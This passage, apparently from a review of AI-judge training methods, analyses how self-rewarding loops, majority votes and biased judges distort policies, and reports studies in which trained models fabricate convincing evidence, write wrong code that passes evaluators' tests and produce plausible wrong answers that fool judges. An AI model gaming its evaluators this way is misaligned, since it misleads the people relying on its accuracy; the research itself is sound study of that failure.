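$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y|x)\,e^{\log \pi_t(y|x)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_t(y|x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. With $\beta = 0.1$, each round raises the probabilities to the 11th power before rescaling, so an answer that was twice as likely as another would become 2,048 times as likely if training reached the optimum.

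Sharpening is useful when the policy's most likely answer is usually right. A user then gets from one sample the answer that previously required sampling many times and picking the most common one. When the most likely answer is wrong, sharpening makes the policy wrong more often.

### Majority votes and confidence

On questions with a short final answer, a trainer can count votes instead of using a judge. The model solves the same problem many times, and the most common result serves as the label. Self-consistency preference optimisation uses a solution with the most common result as the chosen answer and one with an uncommon result as the rejected answer. Test-time reinforcement learning rewards every solution that matches the most common result, and trains on the test questions without seeing the correct answers.

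*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that the majority answer was more accurate than a single answer on three test sets, so the policy can learn from the votes. But accuracy here is an average over questions, and the majority is wrong on some of them.

Suppose the problem is to find what percentage of the original price remains after a shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts it by 20%. The right answer is 96. A policy answers 100 on 60% of attempts, 96 on 30%, and something else on the rest. With enough attempts, 100 wins the majority vote. If an answer that matches the majority gets a reward of 1 and $\beta = 1$, each full round of training multiplies the odds of answering 100 by about 2.72.

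| Answer | Before | After 1 round | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (wrong) | 60% | 80% | 92% | 99% |
| 96 (right) | 30% | 15% | 6% | 1% |

The average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.99, so the training statistics look excellent while the policy stops finding the right answer.

Average accuracy can rise at the same time. Suppose that the policy answers 70 of 100 questions correctly 60% of the time, and that the other 30 are like the price problem. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 51% before training to 69% after four rounds. But on the 30 hard questions, the chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts falls from 97% to 9%.

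Song and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their loop, which used the model's own judgements instead of votes. With each round, the model became more likely to find a right answer when given a few attempts, but less likely when given many. They suggest that the model misjudges rare correct answers and may converge on wrong ones.

Using confidence as the reward has a similar effect to counting votes. In Ou and colleagues' comparison, a confidence-based method that had worked for mathematics scored 52.1% on general questions, against 52.4% for the untrained model. They argue that the method concentrates probability on a few answers, which suits a problem with one solution but not open-ended writing.

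### When the loop makes a model worse

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, ran the self-rewarding loop for three rounds on safety questions. They used GPT-5 to assess both the models' answers and the models' judgements of those answers. Answer quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 86.6% to 90.1% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but fell from 88.6% to 45.4% for Llama-3.2-3B. Llama-3.2-3B's agreement with GPT-5 about its own answers also fell, from 71.8% to 44.4%.

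To find out why a loop collapses, researchers corrupted some of an 8-billion-parameter model's labels, which lowered its initial agreement with GPT-5 from 84.8% to 72.1%. They then compared the normal loop with one whose judge was frozen, using the same first update for both. Over the next two rounds, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 points in the normal loop but by only 0.1 with the frozen judge. When initial agreement was 17%, it fell by a further 48.8 points in the normal loop and 6.0 with the frozen judge.

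Wrong labels therefore did much more damage when the judge learned from them too. The policy and the judge are the same network, so an update that makes the answers worse can also make the next set of labels worse. Freezing the judge prevents this, but it rules out the improvement in judging that Yuan and colleagues hoped for. Correcting some of the model's wrong labels, instead of adding errors, raised its final answer quality to 95.6%, which suggests that even partial outside checking can help.

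Zhu and colleagues found that the turning point varies with the model and the task, so no single level of initial agreement makes the loop safe in general. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the loop roughly broke even when initial agreement was 80.6%.

### The case for training on consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models for consistency more often, because many failures are invisible when a trainer looks at one answer at a time. For example, a model may agree with whatever opinion a user expresses, and each reply may look reasonable until someone compares it with the reply to a user who holds the opposite view. *Position* proposes scoring related answers together, with 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they aren't. Self-judged RLAIF is one case in this framework, in which the model's behaviour has to be consistent with its own evaluations.

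Inconsistent answers can reveal a mistake without an answer key. If a model contradicts itself on two versions of the same factual question, at least one answer must be wrong. Comparing the versions can provide more information than a vote on a single question. A model might answer 100 to the price problem but correctly work out that £100 becomes £120 and then £96. Comparing the two answers would expose the error.

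But consistent answers can all be wrong, and a model can become consistent by giving vague or overcautious answers to everything. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend combining the consistency score with ordinary training:

$$\max_\theta\;\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures performance on known answers or some other reward, $\phi$ is the consistency score, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. They also suggest using consistency for a final refinement that limits how far the policy can move. These proposals are more cautious than a closed self-rewarding loop, because something other than the model's agreement with itself constrains the result.

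They don't want models to be perfectly consistent, but they leave open the question of when consistency training would make a model too rigid. One of their examples, training a model to state how likely it is to be right, needs outside information about which answers were correct. They also cite experiments by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with users, though those models were built to study the problem.

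## How training magnifies a judge's bias

An AI judge can mislabel pairs at random (label noise) or consistently favour something other than quality, such as length (judge bias). Random mistakes largely cancel out over many pairs, but bias doesn't, and training can turn a judge's slight bias into a strong one in the policy.

### Noise and bias

Suppose the better of two answers should win 90% of comparisons, and random errors flip 20% of the labels. In every 100 comparisons, the better answer keeps 72 of its 90 wins and gains 2 that it should have lost, so it still wins 74% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its lead in reward falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The policy learns the right preference, but more weakly. If the two answers are equally good, random flips leave each winning half the time, so they don't create a preference.

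Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1, which implies a reward difference of $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. In the formula for the best policy, a reward difference of $c$ multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{c/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A policy that wrote the longer answer half the time before training would write it 98% of the time afterwards. Labelling more pairs wouldn't help, because it would only measure the 60% more precisely.

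Hard labels, which record only the answer the judge rates as more probably better, can magnify a bias further. If a judge gives the longer answer a probability of 0.6 in every pair, hard labels mark the longer answer as chosen every time, and the model can keep shifting toward longer answers until training ends.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, proved that a bias shared by all the annotators can't be detected from their labels alone. Raising every annotator's bias towards a feature and lowering the feature's true value by the same amount leaves the predicted labels unchanged. They also showed that the policy can't represent differences between annotators, because its input doesn't include who labelled a pair. When one AI judge labels every pair, there are no other annotators to offset its bias.

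In one test of this effect, researchers added signatures to answers from UltraFeedback. The names suggested a gender and an ethnicity, and 60 simulated annotators favoured some names over others. Their average preference was about 1.0 in log-odds, enough for a favoured name to win about 73% of comparisons between equally good answers. After DPO, a small Qwen model signed with a woman's name 96% of the time, up from 50%. The probability of a name associated with Black Americans rose from 52% to 99%, although a third of the annotators had the opposite preference.

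### How far real training goes

Real runs usually stop before the optimum, often after one or two passes through the data. In the length example, reaching the optimum requires a gap of about 4 nats between the two answers. A judge who picks the longer answer 60% of the time initially produces only a fifth of the net push that one who always picks it would, and the push fades as the gap grows. But a run that gets only halfway, to 2 nats, still turns an even split into 88 to 12 in favour of the longer answer.

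Repeated rounds can move the policy past the first optimum. If each round uses the latest policy as its reference model, the penalty limits only how far the new policy moves from that one, and the shifts add up. If each round shifts the log-odds of a feature by 2 nats, an even split becomes 98 to 2 after two rounds and 99.8 to 0.2 after three. The shifts continue only while paired answers still differ in the feature. A yes-or-no feature eventually appears in both answers, but their lengths can nearly always differ. In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, the average answer more than doubled in length over two rounds.

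Policies also pick up some features more easily than others. Ferrara and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on MultiPref, a dataset of judgements by 227 real annotators, who favoured longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting about equally. DPO increased the average answer length from 289 tokens to 385, but the share of answers with Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, which was within the variation between runs. However, the policy's implicit reward did favour formatting, so a policy may have learned a bias towards a feature even if the feature's rate in its output is stable.

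### Position

Position bias differs from a judge's other biases because an answer's position isn't part of its text. If a script puts the two answers in random order, the judge's preference for the first position produces random errors, and the policy can't learn it. If the script always puts the stronger model's answer first, the same preference becomes a bias towards that model's style.

Stronger judges are now fairly consistent when the order of the answers is swapped. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested 12 judges on 2,205 human-labelled pairs of answers in seven languages. On average, the judges picked the first answer in both orders on 15.0% of pairs, and the second in both orders on 4.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same verdict in both orders about 87% of the time and had almost no overall lean towards either position. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same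 verdict only 31% of the time, and picked the first answer in both orders on 45.7% of pairs.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters* that four older families of open models changed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. Independent random errors can't explain a rate that high. If a judge chooses answer A with probability $p$ each time, regardless of order, it contradicts itself with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. Judging in both orders turns these pairs into ties, which discards any real information in the verdicts.

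### Length

A longer answer may be better, so a judge that often prefers longer answers isn't necessarily biased. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore compared judges with people on the same pairs. The judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%. For overall quality, the gap between judges and people was negligible when the answers were within 25% of each other in length, but 9.1 percentage points when one was at least twice as long. The longer answers also differed in content, so the judges may have been responding to something other than length.

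The average excess corresponds to about 0.20 in reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the longer answer would be about 7 times as high at the optimum under the judges' labels as at the optimum under the human labels, even though the excess looks small.

Editing answers can show whether a judge is responding to length or content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) pairs original answers with padded or shortened versions. A judge that prefers the original in both cases is responding to content, while one that prefers the longer answer in both may simply favour longer answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of the four judges it compared.

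Developers can correct for length in the DPO loss. Ferrara and colleagues' method adds a bias term, $\theta$, for a feature that the developers name:

$$-\log\sigma(m+\theta\,\Delta)$$

Here $m$ is the usual margin, and $\Delta$ is 1 if only the chosen answer has the feature, −1 if only the rejected answer does, and 0 otherwise. In the example with the 60% judge, the right value of $\theta$ is 0.41. With that value, each win for the longer answer has a weight of 0.4 at the start of training, and each win for the shorter one has a weight of 0.6. The longer answer wins 60% of the time, so the total pushes toward longer and shorter answers are $0.6\times0.4$ and $0.4\times0.6$, which cancel.

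On MultiPref, this removed about half of the extra length that DPO had added. R-DPO, an older method that penalises length, removed 77% to 89% of it, but its policies favoured shorter answers more than the annotators did. With a stronger penalty, answers shrank to 138 tokens and the share that used Markdown rose to 70%. SamPO, another length correction, produced slightly longer answers than ordinary DPO did.

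The bias term works only for features that developers have identified and can measure. Developers also have to decide how long answers should be, because the labels don't show how much of the preference for long answers is justified. By default, the method keeps the reference model's rate of the feature, including any bias that model already has.

### Citations, confident tone and formatting

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite pairs of right and wrong answers so that presentation favoured the wrong one. In one test, the wrong answers cited invented studies and institutions. In another, they sounded assertive while the right answers sounded hesitant. In a third, the wrong answers had equations and headings while the right answers were plain text. A fourth test, which already existed, measured the effect of length.

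They also tried two remedies that need no training. A bias-aware prompt warns the judge about a particular bias before it compares the answers. In self-debiasing, the judge gives a verdict, checks it for signs of the bias, and decides again. The table shows the share of pairs on which each judge chose the right answer.

| Judge and method | Invented citations | Confident tone | Formatting | Length |
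|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard prompt | 78.8% | 99.0% | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| with bias-aware prompt | 90.6% | 99.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| with self-debiasing | 84.4% | 99.4% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, standard prompt | 71.2% | 92.4% | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| with bias-aware prompt | 82.8% | 96.0% | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| with self-debiasing | 82.4% | 96.2% | 97.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B, standard prompt | 51.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% | 76.4% |
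| with bias-aware prompt | 74.8% | 96.4% | 90.8% | 75.4% |
| with self-debiasing | 65.6% | 96.2% | 95.6% | 91.6% |

Invented citations misled the judges most, although some of the errors may have been ordinary factual mistakes. Confident tone and formatting had little effect on the strongest judge, but here it could choose between answers by their correctness. It might still favour one style when both answers are right. When answers are equally good, even a slight bias toward one style can decide the label.

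The warning worked best against citations, and self-debiasing worked best against length and formatting. Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 of the 500 citation pairs wrong at first. Self-debiasing corrected 28 of these errors, and the warning corrected 62. In the uncorrected cases, the judge typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still classed its verdict as unbiased because the wrong answer was relevant to the question.

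Both methods work best when developers know which bias to look for. Telling Claude to check for "any systematic bias" raised its accuracy on the length pairs from 94.0% to 94.8%, while naming length in the instruction raised it to 98.6%. Self-debiasing also requires extra calls to the judge. Yin and colleagues tested factual questions with clear answers and didn't train policies on the corrected labels, so it isn't known how much bias would remain after training.

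### A judge's own text

Models acting as judges often prefer their own answers or those of related models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than expected from other judges' rankings, and the effect was significant for all eight judges. In PRIMEAPE, the judge favoured a related model by 5 to 11 percentage points in nine of the 12 pairings.

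A good model should often prefer its own answers because they are better, so how often it votes for itself is a poor measure of bias. Awuni and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing how different judges rated the same model's answers. Qwen answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, a family preference of 7.6 points. Across all four families, the preference averaged 6.7 points, and it barely changed after controlling for human judgements of quality.

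Familiarity may be part of the reason. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable per token for that judge as text from other families. Accounting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%, though that doesn't prove predictability was the cause. Even the 6.7-point average could matter in training. It corresponds to about 0.27 in log-odds, which would multiply the odds of the favoured style by 15 at the optimum with $\beta = 0.1$.

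On a hard question, a judge may also vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model and asked it to judge again. If the judge votes for that answer just as often, self-preference doesn't explain its vote. On a set of general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own worse answers an average of 39.1% of the vote. Subtracting its support for other models' bad answers left 6.8 points. Across 16 models and nine datasets, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

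Some judges prefer other models' answers to their own. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of 10. They measured how often each model chose its own answer whichever order the two answers appeared in, then subtracted how often it consistently chose a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models clearly favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself by 31 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured others by 23. These figures depend on GPT-5 and Gemini being right that the answers were equally good.

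Two other studies found little self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), it disappeared after the researchers accounted for quality and excluded two judges that were poor at telling good work from bad. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) reported only minor family preferences among three judges. Self-preference therefore seems to be real for some judges but often much smaller than it appears from their raw votes, so developers need to measure it for the judge they plan to use.

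Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% by having judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking a majority vote. A more direct remedy is to use a judge from a different family than the models that wrote the answers. This removes the reason for family preference, but not biases that families share. In PRIMEAPE, judges from the same family agreed barely more often than judges from different families. On comparisons that one of the five best judges got wrong, another of the five was also wrong 69% of the time. A majority vote of those five was slightly less accurate than the best single judge.

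### When the test judge is related to the training data

A policy can learn a model's style in training and then score higher for it when a related model grades its answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave this problem its name in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B to imitate each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies.

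The leakage score is the percentage by which a related judge's win rate for a copy exceeds the average of the related and unrelated judges' rates. If the related judge gives a copy a 60% win rate and the unrelated one gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%, because 60 is 20% more than 50. For the Mistral copies trained on GPT-4o and Gemini answers, the score was 23.6%. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, so leakage doesn't occur with every combination.

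The score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the answers. It was 19% to 22% when that model had been trained on the judge's answers, 8.9% when the two were close versions in the same series, and 2.8% when they were more distant members of the same family.

Training on a judge's labels passed on much less of its preferences than training on its answers did. When Li and colleagues first trained a model on human-written answers and then used DPO on pairs that GPT-4o or Gemini had labelled, the leakage score was 5.2%. That is still evidence that a policy picks up some of its judge's preferences from labels alone.

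The judges could barely recognise answers from the models they had taught, but a small text classifier could tell the three copies apart 82.4% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their distinctive style reduced the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting reduced it to 9.8%. Changing individual words helped less, and telling the judge to avoid the bias didn't help. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

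### Features that accompany quality

Training can magnify an irrelevant feature even if the judge doesn't favour it. This happens when the feature is more common in good answers, because the label doesn't record why an answer won. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* by training a model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst.

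When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word 79.4% of the time. But in 41.2% of the preference pairs, only the chosen answer contained the word, while in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. Human annotators produced a similar imbalance. After either DPO or reinforcement learning, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to nearly 100%. Answer quality also improved, so a developer who checked only quality would have considered the training a success.

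When answers containing the keyword were only slightly better, taking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised the keyword's share from 11.0% to 33.2%, but the share didn't rise when they were no better. The same kind of selection amplified product promotion and political messages. Four independent reward models that penalized the keyword also amplified it, because they gave higher scores to better answers, which were more likely to contain it.

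The biased pairs could also affect other models. Hahm and colleagues trained a reward model on them and used it to train two ordinary models whose answers had no such link. The word's share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. In a separate test of answer selection, mixing 5% of such pairs into ordinary preference data was enough to amplify the bias.

Hahm and colleagues created the link on purpose, and they leave open whether links this strong arise in normal training. Weaker links clearly can, since formatting alone was enough to identify the preferred answer in some of Curci and colleagues' mathematics data.

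Choosing a less biased judge doesn't solve this problem, and the other remedies tested limited the bias only when they also limited the improvement in quality. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features held the word's share to 59% and 67%, but the resulting policies beat the starting model only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third, the share reached 100% and the policy won more than 90% of comparisons. Collecting new pairs from the improved policy and retraining from the original model made little difference for two further rounds. By the fifth round, the word appeared in both answers of so many pairs that it no longer predicted the winner, and its share rose much less, but quality also improved more slowly.

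## Answers that are plausible but wrong

The biases in the previous section mostly concern how an answer is written. An AI judge can also accept a false answer, and training can then make the policy's false answers more convincing without making more of its answers true. This is mainly a concern with reference-free judges, which are given the question and the answer but no known correct answer.

### The judge–truth gap

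On questions with known answers, researchers can treat the judge as a classifier that accepts or rejects each answer, and count its mistakes. As before, $a$ is the share of the policy's answers that are right, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of those and $f$ (its false-positive rate) of the wrong ones. In total, the judge accepts a share $at + (1-a)f$ of all answers. Subtracting the share that are right gives the judge–truth gap:

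$$\text{gap} = at + (1-a)f - a = (1-a)f - a(1-t)$$

The gap is the share of all answers that are wrong but that the judge accepts, minus the share that are right but that it rejects. It measures how much a developer who trusted the judge would overestimate the policy's accuracy. Suppose 20% of the answers are right, and the judge accepts 95% of those and 65% of the wrong ones. It accepts 71% of all answers when only 20% are right, so the gap is 51 percentage points.

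A small gap between the share of answers the judge accepts and the share that are right doesn't prove that the judge is accurate, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers can cancel out. If half the answers are right, and the judge accepts 80% of those and 20% of the wrong ones, it accepts half of all answers. The gap is then zero, even though a fifth of the verdicts are wrong.

The gap can't exceed $1-a$, because at worst the judge accepts every answer. It can be as large as 80 points for a policy that is right 20% of the time, but only 5 points for one that is right 95% of the time.

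Training pushes the gap towards this ceiling by raising $f$. In the first example, 73% of the accepted answers and 97% of the rejected ones are wrong. If a developer paired accepted answers with rejected ones at random, about 71% of the pairs would contain two wrong answers. The policy can learn from those pairs only what makes a wrong answer acceptable to the judge. About 26% would correctly rank a right answer above a wrong one, but no pair would rank a right answer above a wrong one that the judge also accepts.

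### Early evidence from human evaluators

People can make the same mistake. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. They tried two reward models based on human judgements for the question-answering model. For the programming model, they based the reward on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how their evaluators checked code. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

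People accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after training with one reward model, up from 41.0%, and 70.2% after training with the other, up from 46.7%. For wrong programs, acceptance rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The question-answering model fabricated more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong choices. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

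In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question whether ordinary training would produce this effect. They reviewed the code and found what they consider major bugs. In the question-answering experiments, the policy was given only the beginning of most passages during training, and the reward model wasn't given the passage at all, so persuasion was often the only way to earn reward. When they corrected these problems in one experiment, accuracy rose along with the reward. The human ratings still show that people accept many well-argued wrong answers, but the ratings are weak evidence about how often normal training teaches a model to write such answers.

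### A model trained on its own verdicts

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured the judge–truth gap in a self-rewarding loop. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote and scored four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions from GSM8K, and Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones for DPO. A separate program checked final answers against the answer key, but Zhou did not use its results in training.

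On the 1,319 test questions, the judge accepted 71.6% of the answers before training and 93.8% afterwards, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%, so the gap between acceptance and accuracy grew to about 74 points. It would be about 80 points if the judge accepted every answer. In longer runs with five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy remained about the same.

Because the policy and the judge are the same model, the judge might have become more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, untrained model judge the wrong answers from before and after training. Its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The newly accepted answers were shorter on average and no better formatted, with clean-looking steps and wrong arithmetic.

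To test whether DPO itself was widening the gap, Zhou replaced the judge's labels with labels from an exact match against the answer key and kept everything else the same. The gap changed by less than 1 point and accuracy rose by about 3, whereas training on the judge's labels had raised acceptance by 14 points in the same comparison. The judge's labels therefore caused the gap to grow. The policy didn't learn much mathematics from either set of labels in so short a run.

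### Other judges and ensembles

The convincing errors also fooled judges that were not used in training. The table shows the share of the policy's wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of the runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
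| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The effect on Llama was the weakest, but its acceptance of right answers also fell, from 75% to 65%, so it became less accurate on both right and wrong answers.

Requiring all three families to agree helped little. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers after training. All three accepted 55%, barely less than Llama did alone. Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks. Under any voting rule where an extra vote in favour can't hurt an answer, making wrong answers more plausible can't lower the panel's false-positive rate, and generally raises it. This result assumes that the same answers look plausible to every judge. Judges that look for different kinds of error could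 do better.

Training directly against the three-judge panel didn't change accuracy, but it raised the panel's false-positive rate from 41% to 73% and that of Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, from 56% to 85%.

### Committing to an answer first

The judge's ordinary prompt already included an instruction to solve the problem independently. Zhou tried a stronger prompt, with instructions to solve the problem before scoring and to reject the answer when uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions. In commit-first judging, the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

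A short calculation shows why committing first can work. Suppose the judge's own answer doesn't depend on the one it has been shown, and it gets a share $s$ of these questions right. It can accept a wrong answer only by making exactly the same mistake, which can't happen more often than it makes mistakes at all:

$$f \le 1-s$$

Here $s$ was about 93%, so an independent judge could have accepted at most 7% of the wrong answers. Under the ordinary and the stronger prompts, the judge accepted about ten times that share, so its verdicts can't have come from solving the problems independently. Zhou calls this anchoring, meaning that showing the judge an answer biases it towards that answer.

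Some of the improvement may come from the judge writing out more working, rather than from reduced anchoring. In later runs with a Gemma policy, for example, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while a judge that solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer could write up to 2,048.

Having the judge solve the problem first also works when the judge provides the training reward. Zhou rewarded the policy for matching an answer that the judge had worked out without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

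Committing to an answer first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou also had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, let a judge pick the best, and ran tests on its choice. When the judge wrote its own solution first, the gap fell from 38 points to 23 with an 8-billion-parameter judge, but rose from 59 to 64 when Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs. Qwen3-1.7B's solutions were mostly wrong, so they were a poor standard for comparison.

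### How much depends on low accuracy

Zhou deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low by requiring a fixed reply format and switching off its reasoning mode. The policy solved about 20% of the questions, while the judge could solve 93%. This made room for a large gap and gave the commit-first judge a big advantage over the policy. When policy and judge are closer in ability, they are likely to share more mistakes, and the commit-first check doesn't catch shared mistakes.

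With normal reasoning, base accuracy was 76% to 88%, and the gap after training was only about 9 to 13 points. The policy was already 89% accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and the judge slightly underestimated its accuracy there.

The gap can be small even when the judge is poor, if the policy gives few wrong answers. In one run with normal reasoning, the policy was 84% accurate before training and the gap afterwards was 9 points, but the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers. A developer who later used the same judge on harder questions could see a much larger gap.

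Accuracy can also be low when reasoning is unrestricted. In the coding experiment, the small Qwen model reasoned normally and solved about 30% of the problems. Before any training, it accepted 44.5% of its own wrong programs, which gave a gap of about 28 points. When it chose the best of 16 programs, the gap rose to 59 points, counted slightly differently, but the share passing the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

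The effect also varies between runs. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the gap widened from 41 points to between 56 and 63 in three of five runs, but not in the other two. A Llama policy showed a weaker effect, probably because it judged its own answers more strictly, accepting only 13% of the wrong ones at the start.

### Separate judges and ordinary working

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether the problem also arises when the judges are separate, frozen models and the policies show their working. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 worked solutions from GSM8K. Each judge saw a problem and a solution, and gave a yes-or-no verdict on the final answer without reasoning first. Wang used the judge's relative confidence in "Yes" as the reward for GRPO, with no KL penalty.

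None of the 12 combinations of policy and judge gained more than 4 percentage points of accuracy on 200 held-out problems at any point in training, averaged over its runs. Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which started with 33% accuracy.

| Judge | Judge quality (AUC) | Policy accuracy after 150 steps | Answers accepted, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
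|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 33% | 47%, 58% | 16%, 47% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 25% | 57%, 91% | 27%, 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 30% | 60%, 88% | 28%, 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 21% | 59%, 94% | 27%, 89% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 11% | 60%, 91% | 45%, 91% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 2% | 62%, 100% | 43%, 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 9% | 68%, 100% | 45%, 99% |

AUC, measured before training, is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The last column comes from answers sampled during training. The two columns before it come from the held-out problems.

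Judges with a higher AUC failed less badly. Across the 12 combinations, AUC had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the rise in the false-positive rate, measured as a share of the largest possible rise. The 95% interval is wide, from −0.94 to −0.14, because there are so few combinations. Within each model family, the larger judge also failed less badly. But size alone is a poor predictor, since the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave very different results.

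Training with the weakest judges made the policy less accurate. With OLMo-2-1B as the judge, the policy ended with 2% accuracy and 100% acceptance, a gap of 98 points. At its starting accuracy, the largest possible gap was 67 points. Developers can't treat that initial ceiling as a safe upper limit, because it rises when accuracy falls.

Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers. The larger policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems, so the judges' rewards caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so we can't attribute its earlier failure to improve to the judges' rewards. However, it kept 32% accuracy with the correct-answer reward, so the judges' rewards did cause its collapse.

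Training statistics could easily have misled a developer. Under the Qwen2.5-7B judge, the accuracy of the smaller policy's sampled answers rose from 23% to 47% during training, but its most likely answers, which the held-out test uses, were hardly more accurate than before. In the combinations Wang checked, the early rise was mostly sharpening, meaning that the policy gave its existing best guess more consistently. By contrast, quality does improve at first in the over-optimisation curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

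In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly calculated that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28. It then wrote 5 + 8 + 28 = 31, but the sum is 41. The Qwen2.5-7B judge gave the solution a score of 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it.

Most accepted errors were as ordinary as this one. Of 220 accepted answers that the automatic check had marked wrong, 127 used the wrong method, 54 had a calculation error, and 28 misread the problem. Nine of the remaining 11 were correct or defensible, and the other two were a copying slip and an unfinished answer. The policies wrote the same kind of confident solutions as before, rather than strange strings of text that trick a judge.

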